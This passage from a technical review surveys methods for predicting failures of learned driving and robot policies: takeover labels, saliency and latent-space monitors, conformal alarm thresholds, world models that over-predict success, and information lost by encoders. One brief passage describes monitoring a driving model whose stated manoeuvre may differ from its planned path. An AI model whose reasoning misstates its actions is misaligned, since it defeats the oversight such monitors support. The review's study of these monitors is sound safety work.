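When a car drives by camera, a single video frame can reach its network as about 150,000 numbers, none of which stands for "ambulance" or "lane". A random forest would need a short list of meaningful features to learn where errors occur, so researchers instead train a second network, called a failure predictor, to find the patterns that come before a policy's failures.

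Most of the policies in this section learned by copying recorded human behaviour rather than by trial and error in a simulator, so their gaps come from what the recordings left out. Their predictors are also meant to predict all kinds of failure, not only blind spots.

### Scoring a driving model against human drivers

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict a driver's steering angle and speed from the video of a front camera and the car's recent motion. They counted a moment as a failure if the network was too far from what the human driver did:

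$$g_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |A_t - \bar{A}_t| \ge T_a \;\text{ or }\; |S_t - \bar{S}_t| \ge T_s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed, $\bar{A}_t$ and $\bar{S}_t$ are the network's, and $T_a$ and $T_s$ are the tolerances. A warning has to come early to be useful, so the failure predictor learned whether any moment in the next two seconds would be a failure. At four samples per second, its target was

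$$g_{[t,\,t+8]} = g_t \vee g_{t+1} \vee \dots \vee g_{t+8}$$

where $\vee$ means "or". These are the same labels that unreviewed demonstrations provide, except that a tolerance replaces the exact match between two actions.

The data were about 150,000 video sequences from Switzerland, split into three equal parts. The first part was used to train the driving model, the second to train the failure predictor, and the third to test both. The predictor needed separate training data because a driving model makes unusually few errors on the recordings it learned from.

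In the test, a human drove for a fixed share of the time, taking over either in the scenes that the predictor ranked as most hazardous or at regular intervals. The table gives the gain in safety from using the predictor.

| Share of human driving | Tolerance 5° and 2 km/h | Tolerance 7° and 3 km/h | Tolerance 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
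| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

Hecker and colleagues do not define their 350 per cent gain, but the figure makes sense only as a comparison of the failures that remain. If a human took over at regular intervals for 40 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of the failures should remain, compared with about 13 per cent if the predictor chose when to hand over. On the same reading, when a human drove 10 per cent of the time, 59 per cent of the larger failures remained with the predictor, compared with 90 per cent with regular takeovers. The predictor also beat a rule that handed over wherever the driving model was most uncertain.

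The gains were much smaller with strict tolerances, which Hecker and colleagues attribute to noise in the recorded manoeuvres. Junctions also add noise to the labels, because the driving model did not know the destination and could go straight where the driver turned left. A predictor trained on such labels may partly learn to recognise junctions. The test has the same weakness, because it measures agreement with one driver rather than accidents avoided.

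The predictor's output also doesn't include an explanation, and Hecker and colleagues found it hard to tell why it had marked some scenes as hazardous. A search for missing features can at least identify a specific one, such as flashing lights.

### Predicting errors from what the network reacts to

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a failure predictor to estimate the steering error of PilotNet, a network that steers from a single camera image. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 images and computed a saliency map for each one, a grey picture that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the steering. The failure predictor received only this map. To give it enough errors to learn from, they made its training maps with a weakly trained version of PilotNet.

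For steering angles up to 30°, the predictor caught 42 per cent of errors of more than five degrees, compared with 18 per cent for a predictor that received the camera image. Between 30° and 60°, the figures were 56 and 51 per cent, and at larger angles both predictors caught 68 per cent. A saliency map may help because it can show that PilotNet was reacting to a shadow rather than the edge of the road.

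Mohseni and colleagues call these results preliminary. They report no false-alarm rates, which matter because a predictor that always raised the alarm would also have caught every error. A saliency map also leaves out whatever had no influence on the network, so if PilotNet ignores an ambulance, the map may not show it.

### Takeovers as labels

A recorded manoeuvre shows what a person did, but not whether they would have objected to the car's plan. A person's takeover is closer to a judgement of the car because it happens while the car is driving itself. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) describes two predictors, by Kuhn and colleagues, that anticipate disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends and a person takes control. Neither predictor needs access to the driving system's internals. One uses the vehicle's state and the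 number of objects it has detected, and the other uses the sequence of paths it has planned.

People sometimes take over even when the car is not about to fail. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users reported taking over because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the car, sometimes before it had begun a manoeuvre. One driver, describing a left turn through a gap in traffic, said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out" how the car would handle it. Such a takeover produces an error label, although the car might have turned safely.

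Takeovers are also hard to predict. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,793 takeovers from everyday driving with assistance systems and trained models to predict, from five seconds of data, whether the driver would take over in the next three seconds. It scored the models by average precision, on which random guessing gets a score equal to the share of positive cases.

A standard model given the driver's pedal and steering inputs scored 0.478, against 0.120 for guessing. Its score fell to 0.056, against 0.035 for guessing, when the researchers removed those inputs and left at least a second between the data and the takeover. The model had therefore mostly been recognising takeovers already under way. At one false alarm per hour, the best model with the driver's inputs caught 28 per cent of takeovers, and no model without them caught more than 2 per cent.

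The recordings showed only the road ahead, so more cameras might help, but Wang and colleagues think better data on the driver, such as gaze or physiological signals, are more likely to help. If they are right, a predictor trained on takeovers has to learn a good deal about the driver, which is of little use for finding where the car's policy is wrong.

Some recent work uses takeovers to repair the driving model instead. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. Because drivers often react late, they created copies of each correction that began earlier, in half-second steps. They also added variants of the car's own plans for cases where the takeover was unnecessary. A second network learned to rank these candidates, with the path that led to the takeover as a bad example. A candidate from the last six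 seconds before a takeover replaced the recorded path in the training data if it scored clearly higher.

In reconstructions of real scenes, the original model succeeded in 70.9 per cent of cases, a model that imitated the drivers in 75.3 per cent, and the model trained on the improved data in 81.6 per cent. More than half of the total gain therefore came from improving on the drivers' corrections rather than imitating them as given.

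### Reading the driving model's own description of the scene

Newer driving models give a failure predictor more to work with than pixels. They form latents, compressed internal descriptions of what they observe, and some keep separate latents for nearby road users, the road layout and the car's own intended movement. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a predictor on these latents without changing the driving model. The predictor gives each of the $N$ latents a risk score $\ell_n$ and combines them as

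$$\rho = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(\ell_n / \tau)\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the highest scores dominate. A plain average could hide one dangerous pedestrian among many harmless objects. If one of 50 scores is 6 and the others are 0, the average is 0.12, but this formula gives 2.2 with a $\tau$ of 1.

The training labels came from the driving models' failures in a simulator, such as collisions, ignored red lights and wrong routes. The labels marked every moment in the two seconds before a failure as dangerous. For one driving model, the predictor had an AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a score based on how abruptly the car's plans and controls changed.

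When the threshold allowed alarms in 5 per cent of harmless moments, both methods caught only about half of the failures. On average, the new predictor's warnings came about 1.4 seconds before the failures it caught. That is only about half of the 2.72 seconds that drivers took to respond on average in the takeover studies, though the test ignored warnings more than two seconds ahead.

Advani and colleagues tested whether a failure predictor needs the latents. Much like Hecker and colleagues, they counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the path a human driver had taken. A predictor trained on the latents had an AUC of 0.868. A predictor given only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path had an AUC of 0.924, and adding the latents did not measurably improve it.

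The comparison is partly circular, since the planned path also determines whether the moment counts as a failure. But the latents added nothing measurable even when a failure meant coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road. Liang and colleagues compared their predictor with scores computed from plans and traffic, not with a second predictor trained on the same failures. Their predictor's lead may therefore come from the failure labels rather than the latents.

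*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors driving models that output their reasoning in words, and checks whether the planned path matches the described manoeuvre. This can expose a model that describes a stop but plans to accelerate. It would miss the error if a model mistook an ambulance for a white car and drove on, because the description and the path would still match.

### Setting an alarm threshold from successful runs

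Making a robot fail on purpose to collect data can damage the robot or its surroundings, and no set of recorded failures will cover every way a robot can fail. Several methods for robot arms therefore learn only from successful runs. They score how unusual each moment is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate on average.

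Suppose that a robot completes a task ten times, and that the highest scores in the ten runs are 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 23, 26 and 31. The developer accepts a false alarm in at most 20 per cent of successful runs. With $M$ runs and an accepted rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of these scores, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $11 \times 0.8 = 8.8$, so $k$ is 9 and the threshold is 26. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the eleven places before, between and after the existing ten. Two of those places are above 26, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 11, or 18 per cent.

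A stricter limit requires more runs. For a rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives the eleventh-lowest score, but there are only ten scores, so the developer would need at least 19 runs.

The guarantee covers only successful runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs. It does not limit the share of failures that the alarm misses, because the method uses no data from failures.

### FIPER and its two signals

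*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that uses conformal calibration. FIPER monitors policies that plan a short sequence of movements by random sampling, so the same observation can lead to different plans.

FIPER's first signal is an unfamiliar observation. It passes the policy's latent of the observation, $O_t$, through two networks. One network, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f$, learns to reproduce the output of $g$ on successful runs. The two tend to agree on observations like those in the training runs and to differ on new ones, so the score is the distance between their outputs:

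$$s_{obs} = \lVert f(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert$$

The second signal is uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans, depending on the task, and divides the space around the robot into cells. For each future step it computes the entropy of the planned positions,

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans that put the gripper in cell $c$, and adds up the results. If half the plans approach an object from the left and half from the right, the positions are far apart but the entropy is only 1 bit, because the policy has two clear options. If the plans are scattered evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits.

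FIPER sums each of its two scores over a recent time window and raises an alarm only if both totals pass their thresholds. A policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and it may hesitate briefly during a successful run, so neither signal alone is strong evidence of failure.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into position) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). To provoke failures, they changed details such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Two of the four baselines flagged unfamiliar latents, one flagged sudden changes between successive plans, and one flagged unreliable actions.

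The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. FIPER averaged 0.78, and the best baseline averaged 0.69. Different baselines were slightly better than FIPER at sorting and stacking. FIPER's largest lead over the best baseline, 0.85 against 0.67, came from only 20 test runs with the pretzel.

The next table compares FIPER's rule with an alarm on either signal, averaged over the five tasks. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the maximum run length.

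| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Sensitive, varies over time | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals | Conformal, varies over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal | Sensitive, varies over time | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either signal | Conformal, varies over time | 98% | 82% | 8% |
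| Either signal | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

FIPER's headline result is that it predicts 91 per cent of failures, but this result uses a sensitive threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover. At that threshold, FIPER also raises false alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs. If a robot failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, FIPER would catch 91 failures and raise 315 false alarms, so only 22 per cent of its alarms would be correct. With a threshold that the guarantee covers, it catches at most 72 per cent of failures.

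An alarm triggered by either signal comes earlier and misses fewer failures, but it interrupts most successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using it where a failure could injure someone or break expensive equipment. They recommend pairing it with the constant threshold.

Even the conformal thresholds produced more false alarms than the guarantee seems to allow. The researchers averaged their results over limits from 1 to 10 per cent, but the actual false-alarm rates were 13 and 16 per cent. One likely reason is that many test runs involved changed objects, which the guarantee does not cover. Ten calibration runs are also too few to guarantee any limit below about 9 per cent, and the researchers used the same runs to train and calibrate the first signal, which the proof does not allow. Working robots will also meet changed objects, so developers should expect false-alarm rates closer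 to those in the table than to the limit they choose.

FIPER does not train on failures, but the reported results still depended on them. For both FIPER and the baselines, the researchers chose the threshold type and time window length that gave the best results across the test tasks. This treats the methods equally, but a developer with no failures to test on could not choose these settings this way.

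### Predictors that learn from failures

The alternative is to train a classifier on failures as well as successes. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier as a baseline in *UniIntervene*, following an earlier method called Failure-aware RL. The classifier received recent images from two cameras and eight recent estimates of the robot's progress. Its F1 score was only 0.33 when the robot pressed a memory module into a slot and 0.25 when it folded a towel.

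Deng and colleagues explain that some failures are hard to see because a module that is almost in place looks much like one that is fully inserted. The result is stronger evidence against this classifier on these tasks than against failure classifiers in general, because the researchers built it to compare with their own system and because F1 scores also fall when failures are rare.

The labels can be uncertain too. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures and human takeovers, an annotator marks an interval instead of a single moment, from the first frame in which the failure may have begun to the frame by which it has certainly happened. The target length is 10 to 40 frames. Single-frame labels are least reliable around the start of a failure, when a warning is most useful.

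Deng and colleagues' own system, UniIntervene, looks for a lack of progress. It supports robots that learn by trial and error in the real world, where a person would otherwise have to step in whenever the robot gets stuck. A network estimates a value $V$ that should rise from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. It learned from successful runs, in which the label rises steadily with time, and from failed ones, in which it stays at 0. The risk at step $t$ is

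$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i})$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in value over one step. Every step that gains less than 0.005 raises the risk, and recent steps count most. If the value has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, $R_t$ is 0.02. If it has been rising by 0.02 per step and has just reached 0.3, $R_t$ is −0.06.

A second network learns to predict this risk, and UniIntervene intervenes when the prediction is zero or higher. In one successful run with the memory module, the robot took 42 steps, an average gain of about 0.024 per step, so the intervention threshold corresponds to roughly a fifth of that rate. A single bad step does not trigger an intervention if the steps around it went well, which matters because a robot's progress often reverses briefly while it adjusts its grip.

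Once triggered, UniIntervene searches its records for a similar situation in which the robot later made progress, then steers the robot towards the state it reached then. A person still takes over when this fails.

During training on five real tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6 per cent of steps with UniIntervene, 34.3 per cent without it and 24.6 per cent with Failure-aware RL. UniIntervene reduced human control in every task. After training, the robots succeeded in 88 per cent of 100 test runs with UniIntervene, 81 per cent without it and 77 per cent with Failure-aware RL. The difference between 88 and 81 per cent could be chance, but the drop in human effort is large.

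These results measure the trigger and the recovery together. The trigger was also tested by itself on two of the tasks. Its training labels came from rules that searched the estimated values for plateaus and drops, so its F1 score of 0.88, though far higher than 0.33, mainly shows that it learned those rules.

A robot's progress can also be monitored without failure data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a check for inconsistent plans with a model that interprets images and text to judge whether the task is moving forward. Römer and colleagues object that such a model can raise the alarm only once the error is visible. This is too late if the robot has dropped a glass, but early enough to stop it if it is stacking the wrong blocks.

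### Which failures each alarm can catch

An alarm for unfamiliar observations can catch a fallen tree or a broken gripper that nobody thought to label, but it is poorly suited to blind spots. If an ambulance and a white car have the same latent representation, the ambulance looks familiar and the policy's plans are consistent, so neither of FIPER's signals would pass its threshold.

UniIntervene's trigger would miss the ambulance too, because a car that drives past it keeps getting closer to its destination.

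Human disagreement and recorded failures are more promising because they contain direct evidence that continuing to drive was wrong. In one of Advani and colleagues' tests, a network drew lane maps from camera images, and two predictors used the same latents to find its poor maps. The predictor that measured only unfamiliarity had an AUC of 0.729, and the one trained on labelled errors had an AUC of 0.773. Because both used the same latents, this modest gain came from the labels alone.

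Such a predictor also learns the errors in its labels. Hecker and colleagues' method labels a harmless choice of route as a failure, and labels based on takeovers count a nervous driver's discomfort as a failure. The 2018 method first estimates how often a mismatch occurs in safe situations, but none of these predictors does. One way to add that step would be to group similar latents and aggregate the labels within each group, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest for continuous states.

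A predictor also learns only about the kinds of failure its labels cover. It could raise an alarm for unfamiliar observations too, but FIPER's results show that false alarms accumulate quickly under a rule where either signal is enough. More failure data would reduce the need for such a rule, but collecting the data on the road is slow and dangerous, so Liang and colleagues used crashes in a simulator. Their predictor will work on real roads only if real failures resemble the simulated ones.

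## Whether a simulator fails in the way the real world does

A failure predictor trained on simulated failures can learn only from what the simulator shows, and the simulator can be wrong in three ways. It may leave out the cause of a failure, as the simulator without ambulances does, in which case only outside feedback can reveal that cause. It may include the cause but make it too rare or too common. Or it may show the policy succeeding where it would fail in the real world.

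A wrong frequency is easier to correct if developers know the right one, because they can adjust the predictor's scores as they would after oversampling.

A false success does more harm than a missing failure because it labels a dangerous situation "safe". More simulation adds more of these wrong labels and makes the predictor more confident. The 2019 hand-off method is vulnerable to this problem because it labels the agent safe in every simulated state.

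### Simulators that learn from video

In a conventional simulator, programmers write the physics and build each scene. A world model is a simulator that learns from recordings to predict what follows an agent's actions, often by generating video. World models save programmers much of this work and can simulate things that are hard to program, such as a tissue coming out of its box.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet, a world model for robot arms. Starting from one camera image, the robot's policy proposes 20 small movements, and Prophet generates the 20 video frames that should follow. The last frame becomes the starting point for the next 20 movements, and a memory of the previous 60 frames helps keep the video consistent. At the end, a separate model judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. If the policy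 proposes bad movements, the video should show the robot failing, without any risk to a real robot.

The researchers first trained Prophet on a large mixture of robot recordings, then fine-tuned it on BRIDGE, a set of real-robot recordings, using only successful demonstrations. Prophet still generated failed attempts, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. The researchers illustrated these failures only with example videos, and did not count how often the same movements would have failed on a real robot, or how often they would have failed in the same way.

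The evaluation measured how closely the generated videos matched real ones in appearance and motion when the movements were the same. Prophet followed the movements better than the other models tested. But for BRIDGE, the comparison videos came from the same collection of demonstrations, so the scores provide little information about failures.

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether policies improved by practising inside Prophet. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rates of three policies rose by 25 to 30 percentage points. The generated outcomes must therefore have been right often enough to be useful for training, but a policy can improve even if many of the generated failures are unrealistic. In LIBERO, a conventional robot-arm simulator, one policy's success rate rose from 79.9 to 90.1 per cent after practice in LIBERO itself, and to 84.5 per cent after a shorter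 period of practice in Prophet. They attribute the smaller gain partly to errors that build up over long videos.

Two of their observations are reasons for caution when training a failure predictor on such videos. When they used generated failures as negative examples for the model that judges success, it learned to recognise the style of those videos instead of the failure, so they stopped using generated failures as labels for real tasks. The people who recorded Prophet's training demonstrations also sometimes moved an object during a run, and Prophet learned to shift objects in a similar way in some generated videos. The researchers regard this as a sign of fidelity, but an object that moves into place by itself could make a failed run look like a success.

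### Why world models predict too much success

Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because collectors record few failures and often filter them out. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that a world model may therefore learn to predict success from the scene alone and give too little weight to the robot's actions. If $v$ is the predicted video, $o$ the first image and $a$ the actions, then

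$$P(v \mid o, a) \;\propto\; P_{\text{scene}}(v \mid o)\; P_{\text{action}}(v \mid o, a)$$

Suppose that scenes like this one ended in success 20 times as often as in failure in the training videos, and that the current action is 5 times as likely to appear in a scene that fails as in one that succeeds. The model still predicts success, at odds of 4 to 1. Yang and colleagues call this tendency optimism bias.

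To measure the bias, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful recordings, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and executed the altered movements to see what happened. One world model gives each sequence of movements a value, and they counted values above 0.5 as predictions of success. After further training on the official data, the model predicted success for 80 per cent of 484 failures in one group of LIBERO tasks, but for only 69 per cent of the runs that succeeded, so its values could not be used to tell successes from failures.

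A second world model did no better with a real arm that moved a cup. It had been trained on successful demonstrations, and for 27 of 30 failing sequences, its predictions looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure.

Xu and colleagues then added the altered runs, both failed and successful, to the training data. The share of LIBERO failures that the first model rated as successes fell to between 30 and 43 per cent over four training runs. With the real arm, the number fell from 27 out of 30 to 10 for one retrained model and 12 for another. Altered demonstrations taught the model to separate success from failure much better than an equal number of new failures by the robot's policy did. This is probably because an altered run has the same starting point as a successful one, so only the movements can explain the different outcome.

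The repair has limits. In the main test on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the retrained model mistook 38 per cent of successes for failures, up from 31 per cent before retraining. In another group of tasks, it rated only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4 per cent of successes as failures. A model can have a low rate of false successes because it predicts failure almost everywhere. The method also depends on people to choose the alterations. When the researchers left one type of alteration out of the training data, the benefit carried over to it unevenly, so the method is unlikely to reveal a cause of failure that nobody thought of.

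### Comparing how policies fail

In *WorldFailBench*, a different group, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), tested whether policies fail the same way inside a world model as outside it. They ran seven world models on 20 tasks for a two-armed robot in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator. They also ran six of the seven on 10 tasks in LIBERO and on two tasks with a real G1 humanoid robot, sweeping up rubbish and putting clothes in a basket.

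Three to five policies attempted each task 50 times in the reference environment, which was either the conventional simulator or the real robot. The researchers then started each world model from the same first images and let the same policies act on the frames it generated. Two experts labelled every failure by kind and stage, and a third settled disagreements.

The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong object or the wrong order of steps, such as trying to put soap into a closed drawer. In an execution failure, it attempts the right step but does it badly, for example by dropping a cup. The error for kinds is the average difference in how often each occurs. The stage of a failure is the step with the earliest error that prevented success. If $f_s$ is the share of all runs that fail at stage $s$, the stage error is

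$$\sum_s \left| f_s^{\text{reference}} - f_s^{\text{world model}} \right|$$

which can be as high as 200 percentage points.

The third test concerns the scene changes at which success turns into failure. In the two conventional simulators, the researchers moved, turned or resized one object in small steps. In each simulator, they chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points, then estimated the rates again with new runs. A world model passes on a pair if it predicts a higher success rate for the condition that had the higher rate in the simulator.

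The table gives the range from the best to the worst world model. "Rerun" means a second set of runs in the reference environment, which shows how much of the error could be due to chance.

| Measure | RoboTwin, world models | RoboTwin, rerun | LIBERO, world models | LIBERO, rerun | Real G1, world models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in kinds of failure (points) | 15.9–33.5 | 6.1 | 27.1–38.1 | 4.5 | 9.2–23.6 |
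| Error in stages of failure (points) | 63.3–81.7 | 9.4 | 73.9–99.1 | 10.9 | 33.7–83.4 |
| Right direction, object moved | 68.5–49.1% | 100% | 8.9–0% | 95% | – |
| Right direction, object turned | 59.0–25.6% | 95% | 17.5–0% | 85% | – |
| Right direction, object resized | 75.8–28.8% | 100% | 15.4–0% | 90% | – |

The errors are far larger than chance would explain. When one policy sorted blocks by size in RoboTwin, it failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of runs and while placing a block in 16 per cent. In the world model DreamDojo, it failed at those stages in 6 and 46 per cent of runs. A predictor trained on DreamDojo would raise most of its alarms after the stage where the policy fails most often in RoboTwin.

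World models also underestimated how much a scene change matters. In RoboTwin, they predicted too small a change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

This may be partly because the researchers chose pairs where the reference success rate changed sharply. If a world model's success rate changed just as sharply but 20 degrees further on, it would show little or no change within the chosen pair. The test therefore can't distinguish a misplaced boundary from a missing one. The difference matters for a blind-spot predictor, because a misplaced boundary still shows that the bottle's angle affects success.

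The LIBERO results show that world models can also be too pessimistic. When a policy had to put soup in a basket, it failed to grasp the soup in 18 to 36 per cent of real LIBERO runs, depending on the version of the policy, but in at least 98 per cent of runs in DreamDojo. DreamDojo reproduced the right weakness but greatly exaggerated its frequency. Ties count as errors, so a model that predicts failure in both conditions of a pair is scored as getting the direction wrong. This may explain some of the very low scores in LIBERO.

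Most of the benchmark compares one kind of simulator with another. Only the two G1 tasks involve the real world, and they include no scene changes. The labels describe what the robot visibly did, not why, so two failures of the same kind at the same stage could still have different causes.

### A correct success rate can hide the wrong weaknesses

Researchers often judge a world model by whether policies succeed as often in it as they do in reality. But an overall success rate is only what remains after adding up all the failures:

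$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \sum_s f_s$$

Different sets of failures can produce the same success rate. Suppose a policy fails while grasping in 24 per cent of real runs and while placing in 6 per cent, but in a world model it fails while grasping in 6 per cent and while placing in 24 per cent. The success rate is 70 per cent in both, but a developer who trusted the world model would work on placing, even though most of the real failures happen during grasping.

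An average over different scenes can hide a blind spot. If a policy always succeeds with a bottle at one angle and never at another, its average success rate over the two angles is 50 per cent. A world model that predicts 50 per cent at each angle gets the average right but does not show that the angle matters.

None of the seven world models tracked success rates well, so none is a real example of a simulator that gets success rates right but failures wrong. Across the five policies in RoboTwin, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, compared with 0.94 for a rerun. Its correlation for stages of failure was only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for a rerun. A world model can therefore be fairly good at showing which policies succeed more often but nearly useless for showing the stage at which each one fails.

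### When the simulator stands in for people

Developers also simulate people. To test a customer service agent, they often have a second language model play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated customers with real people on 18 retail tasks, such as returning an order. The agent was always GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The researchers sorted tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from none to all five, and chose three tasks from each level. They recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, mostly in groups of about 40, and each person did four tasks.

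The choice of tasks set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50 per cent. With the American participants it was 45.2 per cent, which is fairly close, but at each level of difficulty the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks with a 60 per cent success rate in simulation, and 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation. Chance may explain part of the second gap, since the agent may have failed five times in a row through bad luck.

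The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched by difficulty. The agent caused 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. Most failures with people began with the customer, and the researchers attribute these to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partly followed instructions. A developer who relied on the simulation would concentrate on the agent's own mistakes and might never train it to handle unclear requests.

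The simulated customers also represented some people worse than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

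## When the agent's representation hides the danger from any predictor

Even a predictor trained on realistic failures will miss a danger if nothing in its input distinguishes that danger from a safe situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots tend to occur with features the agent already represents, as they would if ambulances tended to be larger than other vehicles. This assumption can fail completely or in part, and recent work on robots measures how much information about a danger remains in the predictor's input.

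Let $x$ be the real situation, $g(x)$ the observation that the sensors deliver, and $E$ the encoder, the part of the network that turns an observation into a latent. Suppose a predictor $r$ reads only the latent and the proposed action $a$. If two situations have the same latent, then

$$r\big(E(g(x_1)),\, a\big) = r\big(E(g(x_2)),\, a\big)$$

for every action, because the predictor receives the same inputs both times. If driving on is safe next to a white car and dangerous next to an ambulance, and the two share a latent, the predictor must be wrong about one of them. More data, a larger predictor or another threshold can change which error it makes but can't remove the error.

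The limit applies to the 2018 method's random forest, which uses only the agent's own features, and to any alarm that uses only a driving model's latents. A predictor that builds its own representation of the camera image, as Hecker and colleagues' did, can avoid the limit if the image shows the danger.

### What the sensors missed and what the encoder discarded

If $g(x_1) = g(x_2)$, the sensors delivered the same observation in both situations, so every encoder produces the same latent for both, and only another sensor can help tell them apart. If the observations differ but the latents don't, the encoder discarded the difference, and a second encoder that reads the same observation may recover it. For example, a car whose camera image shows an ambulance's flashing lights may need only a better encoder, but if the car could recognise the ambulance only by its siren, it needs a microphone.

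The danger may also have been visible earlier. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that approaches an obstacle hidden behind something else. If the robot's internal state has lost the obstacle's location, the robot may predict a clear path. A better memory would be enough here, without a new sensor or encoder.

Memory can't help if two different situations produce histories that look the same to the agent. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart balancing a pole while moving along a track that extends two metres to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but drops the cart's position and speed. In one simulated run the cart started at rest in the centre, and in another it started 1.5 metres from the centre and was already moving. The pole started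 at the same angle in both runs, and the latents and actions were identical from then on, but the cart left the track after 9.0 seconds in the first run and at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the second. Checking how well the agent predicts its next latent wouldn't help either, because the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is.

Many world models learn by encoding observations as latents and predicting the next latent. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this training can reach its optimum while the encoder discards everything unstable, meaning every quantity that grows unless a controller corrects it. Suppose a system has a stable part that evolves independently of an unstable part. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict its next latent without error and still meet the usual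 extra requirement that latents don't all collapse to one value. But no controller that reads only these latents can keep the system stable.

Their remedy is to make the network also reconstruct the robot's actions from the latents at the start and end of a short period. For linear systems, they proved that exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep everything the actions can change within that period. This protects information such as the tilt of a pole. But how the car steers doesn't affect whether the vehicle ahead is an ambulance, so action reconstruction gives the encoder no reason to keep that information.

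A more direct remedy is to require that the important quantity be readable from the latent. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 encoders for the cart with this requirement applied to its position, and 30 without it. They scored safety from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its edge, then estimated how much safety could vary between situations with the same latent. The median was 0.803 without the requirement and 0.032 with it. A typical encoder without the requirement could therefore confuse a cart at the centre with one about 1.6 metres away. The encoders with the requirement did not predict their next latents any better, so a developer looking only at prediction error would not have known which to prefer.

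### Measuring how much an observation reveals

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and switches to a backup action, such as braking, if the proposed action seems dangerous. Many filters now take the latents of a world model as input. Some of this work explicitly assumes that the danger is visible. For example, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an observation alone shows whether a failure has happened, such as whether a robot has spilled the contents of a bag.

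*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies what happens when that assumption fails and distinguishes two problems. In an estimation gap, the observation doesn't reveal whether the current situation is safe. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it has happened, but the robot can't foresee it.

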